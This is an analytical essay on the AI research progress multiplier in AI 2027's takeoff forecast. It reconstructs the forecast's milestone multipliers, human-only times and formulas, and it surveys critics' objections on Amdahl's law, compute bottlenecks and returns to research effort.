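# The AI research progress multiplier in AI 2027's takeoff forecast

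## What the progress multiplier measures and how it becomes a date

The AI research progress multiplier measures how much faster AI software improves when researchers have AI to help them. At a multiplier of 5, one week of research with AI yields as much progress as five weeks without it. Forecasters use the multiplier to estimate the length of "takeoff", the time between AI that can do all the coding in AI research and artificial superintelligence, which is AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. AI 2027 forecasts a takeoff of about a year, an estimate that depends mostly on the multiplier.

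The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might become superhuman, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December. Five research supplements came out with the story. In one of them, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain why they think superintelligence could follow automated coding so quickly.

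The takeoff supplement had limited influence on the story, according to Lifland in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. The team did the takeoff forecast fairly late and changed little in response, because making the story's takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland said the forecast helped them place the milestones relative to one another, but otherwise mainly explained their reasoning. AI Futures Project's *Research* page describes a larger role, introducing the supplements as forecasts on which the scenario relies. The story's numbers differ somewhat from the supplement's, which fits Lifland's account. When OpenBrain automates coding, its multiplier is 4 in the story and 5 in the supplement, and superintelligence arrives four months earlier in the story than in the supplement's median forecast. A mistake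 in the supplement therefore weakens the case for a one-year takeoff but doesn't automatically invalidate the story.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding automation arrives in March 2027 because that is when it happens in the story. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but they did not think automation by that date was more likely than not, and Lifland's own median was 2030. A reader can't just move all the later dates back three years to match that median. Lifland told AXRP that early automation of coding would be a sign that new capabilities take relatively little computing power and algorithmic progress to reach, which would also point to a faster takeoff.

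The takeoff forecast also assumes no growth in training compute, the computing power used to train a model. All gains after March 2027 therefore have to come from algorithmic progress, which means getting more capability from the same computing power. The forecast focuses on software because the feedback is quicker. A company can apply a better algorithm almost at once, while a better chip design takes a long time to reach production at scale.

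### The question behind the number

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier by comparing two versions of the leading AI company. One carries on as normal and uses AI wherever it speeds up algorithmic progress. The other may not use AI for that purpose. Neither may scale up its computing power by more than about 1%. The multiplier is the N at which N weeks without post-2024 AI produce as much algorithmic progress as one week with it. (The team now calls this quantity "AI software R&D uplift", and in December 2025 it replaced the whole model with the one in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).)

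AI Futures Project defines algorithmic progress broadly, counting paradigm shifts, such as the move from game-playing agents to large language models, as well as routine efficiency gains. It excludes growth in computing power, which it credits with about half of current AI progress. When OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 10 in June 2027, its overall progress runs at only about five times the normal pace, because its computing power is still growing at the old rate.

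The multiplier covers the entire research process, including the time experiments take to run, so it is far lower than the combined speed of the AI workforce. By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any human, each thinking about 50 times faster than a person. Together they speed up algorithmic progress by only about 50 times, because they are short of computing power for experiments.

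The remaining details of the definition are awkward, as Kokotajlo and Lifland admit, but anyone applying the multiplier to a real company needs them. The no-AI company's researchers study AI models, so a total ban on AI would make no sense. The company may use AI in a "static role", either as the subject of experiments or as a fixed part of training, for example to generate synthetic data, but it may not use AI to think up, rank or code experiments, or to improve the training process.

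Kokotajlo and Lifland give the no-AI company the workforce and computing power that OpenBrain would have had if the trends from before research automation had continued, rather than the staff and chips of the company under study. They use this same baseline for every company.

The baseline is contrived so that changes in a company's staff or computing power don't distort the multiplier. Suppose a company makes ten units of progress a week with AI, and its researchers alone would make two, giving a multiplier of 5. If the company then fired half of those researchers because AI had made them redundant, progress with AI would hardly change, but the remaining staff alone would make perhaps one unit a week. Without a fixed baseline, the multiplier would jump to about 10 with the same AI. A large delivery of chips would also distort the figure, since AIs can make better use of abundant computing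 power than people can. Kokotajlo and Lifland call their fixed baseline the "least bad solution" they have found. A company can't calculate its multiplier from its own records alone, because it would have to estimate what a partly fictional workforce would have achieved.

The multiplier also does not account for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. AI Futures Project illustrates this with the cost of training a model as capable as GPT-4. Suppose ordinary human research has halved this cost every year. If the multiplier suddenly rose to 100, the cost would at first halve every 3.65 days. If human researchers would have hit hard limits after five to ten more years, the AIs would hit them after 18 to 37 days. The multiplier would stay at 100 even as absolute progress slowed to a stop.

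The forecast accounts for diminishing returns through a separate quantity, the human-only time. This is how long a fixed population of human researchers, on fixed hardware and without AI help, would need to get from one milestone to the next. If later ideas are harder to find, the human-only time is longer. Lifland explained to AXRP that dividing this time by the multiplier is valid because the comparison has humans and AIs start from the same state of the art and face the same remaining problems.

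### Four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland split takeoff into three gaps between four milestones. One milestone, the superhuman coder (SC), handles the coding side of AI research, which includes implementing experiments but not choosing them. Using 5% of its computing power, the company must be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best coder. That speed excludes time spent waiting for experiments, which the multiplier includes.

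The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard across everything the best human AI researcher does. This mainly adds research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the median researcher and the best one, measured in doublings of the value of their work. For example, if the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), the SIAR's must be worth sixteen times the best researcher's (four doublings). The earlier requirements on speed and numbers still apply. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) must have this kind of superiority in every cognitive task, compared with the best and the median professional in each whole field.

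| Milestone | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median, 80% interval) | Forecast date (median, 80% interval) | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 15% chance of zero; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| SAR | 25 | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | August 2027 |
| SIAR | 250 | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | November 2027 |
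| ASI | 2,000 | none | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | December 2027 |

The 15% covers the possibility that coding is the last skill AI masters, so that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland based the other figures on a mix of small surveys, rough calculation and judgment. They attribute the differences between the last two columns to adjustments they made after settling the story's timeline.

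Kokotajlo and Lifland say they lacked time to model uncertainty in the multipliers, so the spread in the forecast dates comes only from the human-only times. That spread is already very wide. The model gives a median of about one year, but also at least a 10% chance that superintelligence takes until after 2100, given fixed training compute.

### From human-only years to calendar time

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a simulation to convert human-only time into calendar time, because AI keeps improving between SC and SAR. The multiplier rises from 5 at the start of the gap to 25 at the end, and a footnote specifies that the growth is exponential. Dividing the four human-only years by the starting multiplier would ignore this growth and give 0.8 years.

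They do not print a formula, but one can be reconstructed from that description. Call the human-only time H, the starting multiplier a and the final multiplier b. Let p be the share of the gap already covered, from 0 to 1. If the multiplier grows by a constant factor for each equal step of progress, its value at p is a × (b/a)^p. A small slice of the gap, dp, would take humans H × dp years, and with AI it takes that long divided by the current multiplier. Adding up all the slices gives the calendar time T:

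T = (H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

- **SC to SAR:** (4/5) × (1 − 5/25) / ln 5 = 0.8 × 0.8 / 1.609, or about 0.40 years.
- **SAR to SIAR:** (19/25) × (1 − 25/250) / ln 10 = 0.76 × 0.9 / 2.303, or about 0.30 years.
- **SIAR to ASI:** (95/250) × (1 − 250/2,000) / ln 8 = 0.38 × 0.875 / 2.079, or about 0.16 years.

The published medians are 0.3 years from SC to SAR, 0.3 from SAR to SIAR and 0.16 from SIAR to ASI. Most of the mismatch in the SC to SAR gap comes from the 15% chance that the gap is zero, which lowers the median human-only time from 4 years to about 3.4 and the median calendar time to about 0.34. The same adjustment puts the 90th percentile for that gap at roughly 0.95 years, which is the published figure. If "exponential" instead means that the multiplier grows at a steady rate in calendar time, the fit is worse, with 0.19 years from SAR to SIAR and 0.11 from SIAR to ASI.

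Kokotajlo and Lifland give the 80% interval for SAR to SIAR as 0.04 to 56 years, but the 56 is probably a misprint for 5.6. The formula converts their human-only interval of 2.3 to 380 years into 0.04 to about 5.9 years, and only an upper end of about that size is compatible with the 2034 in their table.

Since the multipliers are fixed, each gap has an average multiplier, H divided by T. It is about 10 from SC to SAR, 64 from SAR to SIAR and 590 from SIAR to ASI. These averages are closer to the starting multiplier than the final one because the slow early part of a gap takes most of the calendar time. Between SC and SAR, the first half of the work takes almost 70% of the time. The lower multiplier of each pair therefore affects T more. If a superhuman coder sped up algorithmic progress by 2.5 times instead of 5, the gap from SC to SAR would take 0.63 years instead of 0.40.

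The averages help show where other forecasters disagree with the model. Four forecasters from the company FutureSearch, whom AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits with independent forecasts, put the SAR in October 2027, three months later than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. Three of them also forecast the gap from SAR to SIAR. Their combined median for the human-only time was 11.5 years, well below the 19 in the table, but they expected the gap to take a year of calendar time. This implies an average multiplier of around 12, compared with 64 in the model, though the estimate is rough because it divides one median by another and draws on only three people. The forecasters seem to have thought that the remaining research would be easier, and the help from AI much smaller, than in the model.

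The median forecast for the entire takeoff is thirteen months, ending in April 2028, even though the three published medians for the individual gaps add up to only about nine months, which would put superintelligence in December 2027. The totals differ because each gap's distribution has a long tail of very slow outcomes and no matching tail of fast ones, since no gap can take less than zero time. Suppose two unrelated gaps are each equally likely to last one, two or six months. Each has a median of two months, but five of the nine equally likely combinations add up to seven months or more, so the median total is seven months rather than four. A single slow gap is enough to make the total long, and adding more gaps raises the chance of getting at least one.

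In the actual simulation, a long human-only time from SC to SAR tends to go with a long one from SAR to SIAR. This correlation shrinks the effect, because the medians would add up if the gaps were always long or short together. Lifland described the same effect to AXRP in more recent forecasts. The median dates for automated coding and for AI that outperforms top experts at practically everything were three years apart, but the median time between the two events was only 1.25 years.

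## How the multipliers and human-only times were estimated

Kokotajlo and Lifland had no measurements of how much a superhuman coder or researcher would speed up AI research, so they guessed, with help from a few small surveys. They ran out of time to each estimate every number and compare, so Kokotajlo chose some and Lifland chose others. To the extent that the forecast represents one person's view, it is closer to Kokotajlo's. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the forecast, also relies substantially on such judgment, since only some of its parameter values rest on data.

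### A superhuman coder: 5

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster, but people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for them to finish. To estimate the overall effect, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways abundant coding labor could get more out of a fixed supply of computing power, and guessed a range for each.

The largest gain, a factor of 1.5 to 3, comes from flexible prioritization. A company normally divides its chips among several teams, because a team that had all of them would leave them idle while it wrote code. Raising one team's share from 20% to 100% might make it only 1.5 times faster. If coding took almost no time, the same increase could make the team about five times faster, so the company could temporarily give all its chips to its most urgent project.

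Teams would also have more reason to run smaller experiments and to favor work that needs little computing power (1.2 to 2). AI coders could waste less computing power by checking each experiment for bugs beforehand, watching it run and stopping it once the result was clear (another 1.2 to 2). They could also build more complex experiments that test several variables at once (1.1 to 1.5). But copies of one model share blind spots, which might slow research slightly (0.8 to 1).

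Multiplying these ranges gives 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on 5 and stress that it is a guess. They saw reason to go higher because a superhuman coder would also help a little with choosing experiments, and reason to go lower because the same method gave an implausible answer for the next milestone. No survey supports the 5, even though it affects the length of the first gap more than the 25 does.

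### A superhuman AI researcher: 25

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried three methods for the superhuman AI researcher. The first started from the coder's multiplier of 5 and extended the list of gains behind it. The new gains came from prioritization, debugging and smaller experiments (1.5 to 3 each), fancier experiments (1.1 to 1.5), and better research taste, through both the quantity of thinking (2 to 8) and its quality (1.5 to 5). Even with a heavier penalty for lost diversity (0.3 to 1), the estimate was 417, with a 90% interval of 130 to 1,900. They set it aside because it "feels too high".

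A product of seven guesses can easily be wrong by that much. If each guess were 50% too high, the product would be 17 times too high, which is the whole difference between 417 and the 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose. They had something to compare the 417 with, and they rejected it. But they kept the same method for the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, where they had no such comparison. If each of the five factors behind that estimate were just 20% too high, correcting them would lower the product from 5.8 to 2.3.

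The second method starts with a simpler scenario and adds one change at a time. Suppose OpenBrain replaced each of its researchers with a digital copy who worked 30 times faster. The chips would be no faster, so each copy would have a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work it experienced. Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls to estimate how much this would limit the speedup.

On Twitter, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times the computing power. The median was between 1.2 and 2 times, toward the upper end. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer to the same question was 1.18. The Slack poll also covered the case that mattered here, working with a tenth of the computing power. Answers ranged from 0.2 to 1 times the current speed, with a median of 0.6. That median is based on six figures from five replies, because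 one reply gave separate figures for theoretical and empirical work.

The people on Slack seemed to depend less on computing power than the people on Twitter, who may in turn depend on it less than researchers at leading AI companies. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore lowered the 0.6 to 0.4. If every tenfold cut in computing power leaves 40% of the speed, a thirtyfold cut leaves 0.4^(log 30 / log 10). They give this as 0.22, but it is actually 0.26. The workforce would then make progress about 7.8 times as fast as before, compared with their 6.6, which they rounded up to 7. The rest of the calculation builds on that 7:

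| Change to the workforce | Factor (90% interval) | Running total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times faster | 7 | 7 | Slack poll, adjusted |
| There are 30 times as many workers | 3 (1.5 to 6) | 21 | Judgment |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 (1.25 to 5) | 53 | Survey of eight people, adjusted |
| The workers are less diverse | 0.25 to 0.95 | 26 | Judgment |

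Correcting the arithmetic would raise the final 26 only to 28 or 29. Lowering 0.6 to 0.4 matters much more. With the poll's actual median, the first step would be 14 and the result about 52. Lifland wanted to raise the 7 to about 10 because AIs can work around the clock, but Kokotajlo preferred to leave it, partly because the poll had covered only a tenfold cut and he didn't want to extrapolate further from it.

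The factor of 3 for extra workers came from brainstorming what they could do while computing power was scarce. For example, they could design and analyze each experiment more carefully, or pursue theory and other work that needs few experiments.

The 2.5 comes from a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go at their company if everyone were as good as its best person than if everyone were as good as its median person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed a factor of 4 before seeing the answers, and the median of the eight replies was 6.25. A real company already employs some of its best people, so it would gain less than an all-median one. They assumed it would gain half as much on a logarithmic scale, so they took the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

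The third method uses a survey reported in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). In March 2024, researchers interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They asked each to imagine that the company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing at its usual rate. The interviewees then estimated how long it would take to make the progress that would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years, though some chose other periods. For the shortest period each person considered, the answers imply speedups of 1.5, 3, 3.3, 10 and 20. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the geometric mean of these, which is about 5.

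The takeoff forecast doubled the 5 because the question covered all AI progress, about half of which comes from growth in computing power. It then multiplied by 2.5 because the interviewees had imagined copies of ordinary employees as well as the best ones. The result was 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112. Because this was so close to 26, the forecast used 25.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both methods use the same 2.5, from the same eight friends. The third method also leaves out the discount for lost diversity. It should apply there too, because the interviewees imagined copies of every employee, while superhuman researchers would mostly be copies of one another. Applying the discount would cut the 24 to about 12. The later multipliers are built on this one, so they would also halve, and the last two gaps in the forecast would take twice as long.

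The interview study was also not entirely separate from AI 2027. According to Forethought's *Jared Leibowich* page, Leibowich wrote it with Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson. Jurkovic also worked on *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), AI 2027's forecast of when superhuman coders will arrive. Lifland and Romeo Dean gave feedback on the interview report. Forethought warns that the interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks and best represent people who expect relatively quick AI progress. Even so, most interviewees named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

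The interviewers also asked about individual sources of speedup, such as experiments without bugs or better use of resources. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied these answers together, the average was 14, almost three times the 5 from the direct question. This gap supports their distrust of the 417, but only weakly. Most of the individual answers were about the experimental part of a project, so their product isn't an estimate of overall progress. One person also has an outsized effect on the average, with four answers that multiply to nearly 3,000 (using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints) and a direct answer of 20. Another person's answers multiply to only about 1.5, half of that person's direct answer.

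### Superintelligence: 250 and 2,000

The last two multipliers depend on how much research taste can improve. When the surveyed friends considered research taste alone, their median estimate of an all-best company's advantage over an all-median one was 3.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this number instead of 6.25 because they expect engineering to matter less once AIs have automated research. A superintelligent AI researcher is two median-to-best steps above the best human, so the multiplier rises by a factor of 3.25², or roughly 10, from 25 to about 250. Using 6.25 would give almost 1,000.

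This extrapolates a pattern among one company's staff to minds far beyond any human. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the extrapolation is safe because they see no sign that returns flatten among the best researchers, and they believe experiment selection could become at least 1,000 times better than that of top humans before reaching the limits of intelligence. Forethought's interviewees were divided. One argued that noise in experimental data limits how well anyone can choose experiments. Another thought a small share of experiments probably accounts for most of the value, so there would be much more to gain from choosing well.

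Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the distance from SIAR to artificial superintelligence is 1.25 times the distance from SAR to SIAR. Somewhat less than one such jump would take the AI from outperforming one company's researchers to outperforming the whole field by the same margin, and another half jump would extend that superiority to every cognitive task. At a factor of 10 per jump, the multiplier would grow by a factor of 10^1.25, or about 18, to around 4,400. They reduced the 18 to 8 because they expect each further improvement to take more effort, which gave a multiplier of 2,000.

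That reason seems inconsistent with their definition, which accounts for diminishing returns in the human-only time. But the choice makes little difference, because a final multiplier of 4,400 would shorten the last gap by only about two weeks.

### The human-only times

Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times are rougher than the multipliers and probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo had ideas for some of the estimates, and Lifland extended them to the other milestones.

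For the gap from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what the coder might still lack:

| What it would take to get from SC to SAR | Probability | Human-only time (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| New training that needs no more computing power | 25% | 2 years (1 to 4) |
| New training that needs more computing power | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |
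| A scientific advance | 30% | About 5 years (2 to 15) |

The new training might have an AI manage a team of superhuman coders, replicate a published paper or predict an experiment's result before it runs. If this training needed no more computing power than training the superhuman coder did, engineers would only have to build and test it. If it needed more, they would have to wait for algorithms to become efficient enough, because the forecast holds computing power fixed.

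A scientific advance would be necessary if, for example, research required learning from much less data than coding does. It might also be necessary because the value of research is much harder to judge than whether a program passes its tests. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect solving such a problem to take years but not decades, because AI has overcome many similar barriers in the past decade. They also argue that most obstacles serious enough to prevent a superhuman researcher in 2027 would also have prevented the superhuman coder that the forecast assumes exists. They approximated the three nonzero cases with a single distribution whose median is 4 years.

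For the next gap, from SAR to SIAR, the takeoff forecast uses a formula for diminishing returns instead of casework. The formula assumes that each doubling of cumulative research effort improves AI research ability by the same factor. The gap is twice as large as the one between an AI that matches the company's median researcher and SAR, so it should take twice as many doublings to cross.

Let S be the total effort behind the AI that matches the median researcher, in years of research at the 2025 pace, and let g be the human-only years from there to SAR. The human-only time from SAR to SIAR is then:

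T = (S + g) × [((S + g)/S)² − 1]

Kokotajlo and Lifland put S at about 10, which they call a quick estimate. They put g at 5, which is the 4 years from SC to SAR plus a little for the time between the median-level AI and SC. Getting to SAR therefore raises total effort from 10 to 15, or by a factor of 1.5. Getting to SIAR takes two more increases by the same factor, which bring the total to 33.75. The difference between SAR and SIAR is 18.75 years, which appears as 19 in their forecast.

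The time from SAR to SIAR is very sensitive to g, and rises to 60 years if g is 10. The formula gives 2.3 and about 390 years at the ends of the 80% interval for g (1 and 25 years), close to the published range of 2.3 to 380. But the supplement gives the 90th percentile for the time from SC to SAR as 10 years in one place and 20 in another, and the upper end of the range depends on which is right. If it is 10, the interval for g should probably reach only about 13 years, and the upper end for SAR to SIAR would be around 100 years.

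The same numbers imply a value for r, the number of doublings in AI research ability that come from each doubling of total effort. Raising effort from 10 to 15 is about 0.58 of a doubling. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this increase produces about a fivefold speedup, citing their survey, although the survey's median was 6.25. A fivefold speedup is 2.3 doublings, so r is 2.3/0.58, or about 4. A speedup of 6.25 would make r 4.5, and keeping the fivefold speedup but setting g to 10 would make it 2.3. The 19 years doesn't depend on r, because the formula only counts doublings of effort. Others can use r to compare the forecast with economic models of AI progress, where estimates of r are usually lower.

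The time from SIAR to ASI comes from the same formula with a different exponent. Kokotajlo and Lifland raised the distance from 1.25 jumps to 1.5, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5, to allow for a change in r. They write that r will increase, but only a decrease would justify a longer distance, and elsewhere they expect r to fall. With the median inputs, total effort has to grow from 33.75 years by a factor of 2.25^1.5, which takes another 80 years. Their simulation, which draws from the full ranges, gives a median of 95 years.

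The exponent also explains the upper end of a million years. Changing g alone from 5 to 25 raises the 80 years to about 18,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a million years is probably too high, but they find it conceivable that software progress would slow that drastically without more computing power.

### The outside forecasters

The four FutureSearch forecasters expected slower progress in the typical case but gave less weight to extreme delays. Their median for SC to SAR was 0.55 years, compared with 0.3 years in Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. For SAR to SIAR, the three who answered gave a human-only time with an upper end of 27 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 380 years.

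These forecasts are only a partly independent check, because FutureSearch's forecasters studied Kokotajlo and Lifland's models of the time until superhuman coders before producing their own adaptations, according to *AI 2027 Update* (2026). FutureSearch's reasons for expecting slower progress also concern the period before superhuman coding. According to Schwarz in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the largest disagreement was over how long it would take for AI to become able to handle software projects with only a vague description and no tests. FutureSearch expected this step to take 14 months longer than AI Futures Project did. Schwarz argues that if a project takes a person six months, developers may need about that long to produce training examples or verify an AI's work. The same difficulty could slow the step from coder to researcher, since research results are even harder to check.

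## Objections to the method and the authors' replies

### Tasks that AI can't speed up

A multiplier in the hundreds requires almost every part of AI research to go faster. According to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much the whole can speed up. If 1% of the work takes as long as before, the process can be at most 100 times faster, even if the rest takes no time. At a multiplier of 250, at most 0.4% of the work can go at the old speed, and at a multiplier of 2,000, at most 0.05%.

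The software engineer Steve Newman objected that a few activities could hold down AI 2027's multiplier. He imagined AI research as 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI became much better than people at 190 of them but hardly better at the other ten, those ten would keep the multiplier at or below 100. Newman thought some activities would lag because making a better model requires much more than running experiments, such as collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety.

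Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of this argument. They argued that even if implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, an AI that chose much better experiments could still more than double the rate of progress, because each experiment would be worth more. Newman replied that this treats research as the product of two factors, when it has many parts and strength in one can't always make up for weakness in another.

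Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a stronger reply. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the whole job of the best human researcher 30 times faster, so by definition no important research task stays at human speed. Even if the AIs were only as good as people at Newman's ten activities, and extra copies didn't help, they would finish those activities 30 times faster, which would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the objection. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, while the milestone covers nearly everything that goes into a better model. He still finds the highest multipliers hard to believe, but admits his intuition may be wrong.

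Amdahl's law still applies to the superhuman coder (SC), which speeds up only coding. If coding became 100 times faster and nothing else changed, a multiplier of 5 would require coding to take up about 81% of the research process today. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 5 therefore depends on their guesses about how much better superhuman coders would use the company's chips.

For the later milestones, the dispute moved to the human-only times, meaning how long humans would take to reach each milestone without AI help. An AI that can do everything involved in making a model is harder to build than one that can do a researcher's core tasks. Greenblatt thinks a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Newman considers 1.5 to 10 years unreasonably short for unaided humans to get from a superhuman coder to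 a SAR.

Lifland replied that the superhuman coder will already be broadly capable. Coding projects that take months are often vague and have few intermediate results that are easy to check, so an AI that can handle them should have most of the skills that messier research requires. If he is right, the superhuman coder is harder to build, but the gap after it, which is all the takeoff forecast covers, is short. Neither side has a full list of the activities involved to test its view against. Lifland says he put little effort into defining the range of activities, and Newman has asked for someone with inside knowledge to list them.

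Greenblatt doesn't fully endorse the forecast. He thinks its multipliers are too high and its estimates of how long the research would take humans alone are somewhat too long. These errors would partly cancel out, because calendar time depends on the ratio of human-only time to the multiplier. Overall, he expects a somewhat slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland do, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

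### Too little computing power for experiments

Greenblatt told Newman that a good argument against very high multipliers would have to be about computing power. AIs may think much faster than people, but their experiments run on the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that a company could run short of computing power to run its AI researchers or train new models.

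Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that shortages like these would probably stop a takeoff driven by software alone. They would consider such a takeoff about as likely as not if research needed only thinking, but they believe it also needs data from experiments. They point out that, among the software fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in experiment compute, each around three- to fourfold a year. They also note that better programming tools have automated much of researchers' coding without causing an explosion of progress.

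How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough labor can make up for any shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, progress is limited no matter how much labor a company adds. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, so they borrow one of 0.7 for labor and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they expect a software takeoff to fizzle out before efficiency has improved tenfold.

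In the standard formula for combining two inputs, the ceiling is sensitive to the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose labor and computing power start out equally important, and labor then becomes unlimited while computing power stays fixed. If σ is below 1, research input can grow by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is about 5 at an elasticity of 0.7, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. An elasticity of 0.7 would therefore rule out even the multiplier of 25, and 0.9 would allow 250.

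*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute in AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that labor can easily replace compute.

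Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Such experiments need more computing power as the models grow. This version gave a result of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

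Both estimates are fragile. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. The lower figure is below the threshold of 1, though not by a statistically clear margin.

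Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that experiments need a lot of computing power, and their multipliers already allow for it, which is why the multiplier for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is only 25. They reach higher multipliers because they think better research taste gets more out of the same computing power. An AI that chooses experiments ten times as valuable makes progress ten times as fast with the same number of experiments.

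The dispute over compute depends mainly on how research taste speeds up progress. If taste is just a better kind of labor, the ceiling that compute places on progress applies to it too. If it instead multiplies the value of each experiment, the ceiling rises as taste improves, until there are no better experiments left to choose. There is little evidence either way. Lifland told AXRP that, as far as he knows, nobody has publicly studied how quickly AI improves at research taste as it becomes more capable.

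Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the opposite direction. They imagine three companies with the same total computing power:

| Company | Working time | Researchers and engineers | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Median at a leading AI company |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Similar to today's leading companies |
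| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | As good as the world's best |

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of the time. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as big, so it should also bring a speedup of at least 10, and his best guess is 20. AutomatedCorp resembles a company with SARs, so this gives some support to the multiplier of 25. Anyone who thinks that automation would barely speed up progress has to explain why losing so much labor would slow it down.

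One possible explanation is that companies already balance labor against computing power. A wheat farm with a hundredth of the water would produce far less wheat, but 100 times more water would hardly help. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much, because AI research has kept advancing while its computing power grew by a factor of more than ten million in twelve years. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Slow corporations* (2025) replied that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models didn't grow over that time. The same assumption produced Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic result.

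Greenblatt suggested that AI researchers could aim to build smaller models, which would let them run many experiments close to full size. The commenter agreed this was plausible, but doubted that anyone could have invented reasoning models by experimenting on something as weak as GPT-2. Another commenter pointed out that today's research methods suit today's mix of labor and chips. SlowCorp would do better if the field had developed with as little labor as it has, so imagining it in today's world exaggerates how much labor matters.

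### The dispute over r

Critics also dispute r, which measures how strongly AI research ability responds to research effort. Once AIs do the research, greater ability makes effort accumulate faster. Each doubling of ability then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Erdil and Barnett think r is near or below 1 once computing power and data are taken into account. Tom Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 more recently, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply about 4.

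Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson's estimate is too low because it mostly measures efficiency, meaning how much less computing power it takes to match an old model. They also want to count new capabilities, measured by how much more computing power the old methods would need to match a new model, which may be an enormous amount. For example, they argue that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for new capabilities, but they think this is too little.

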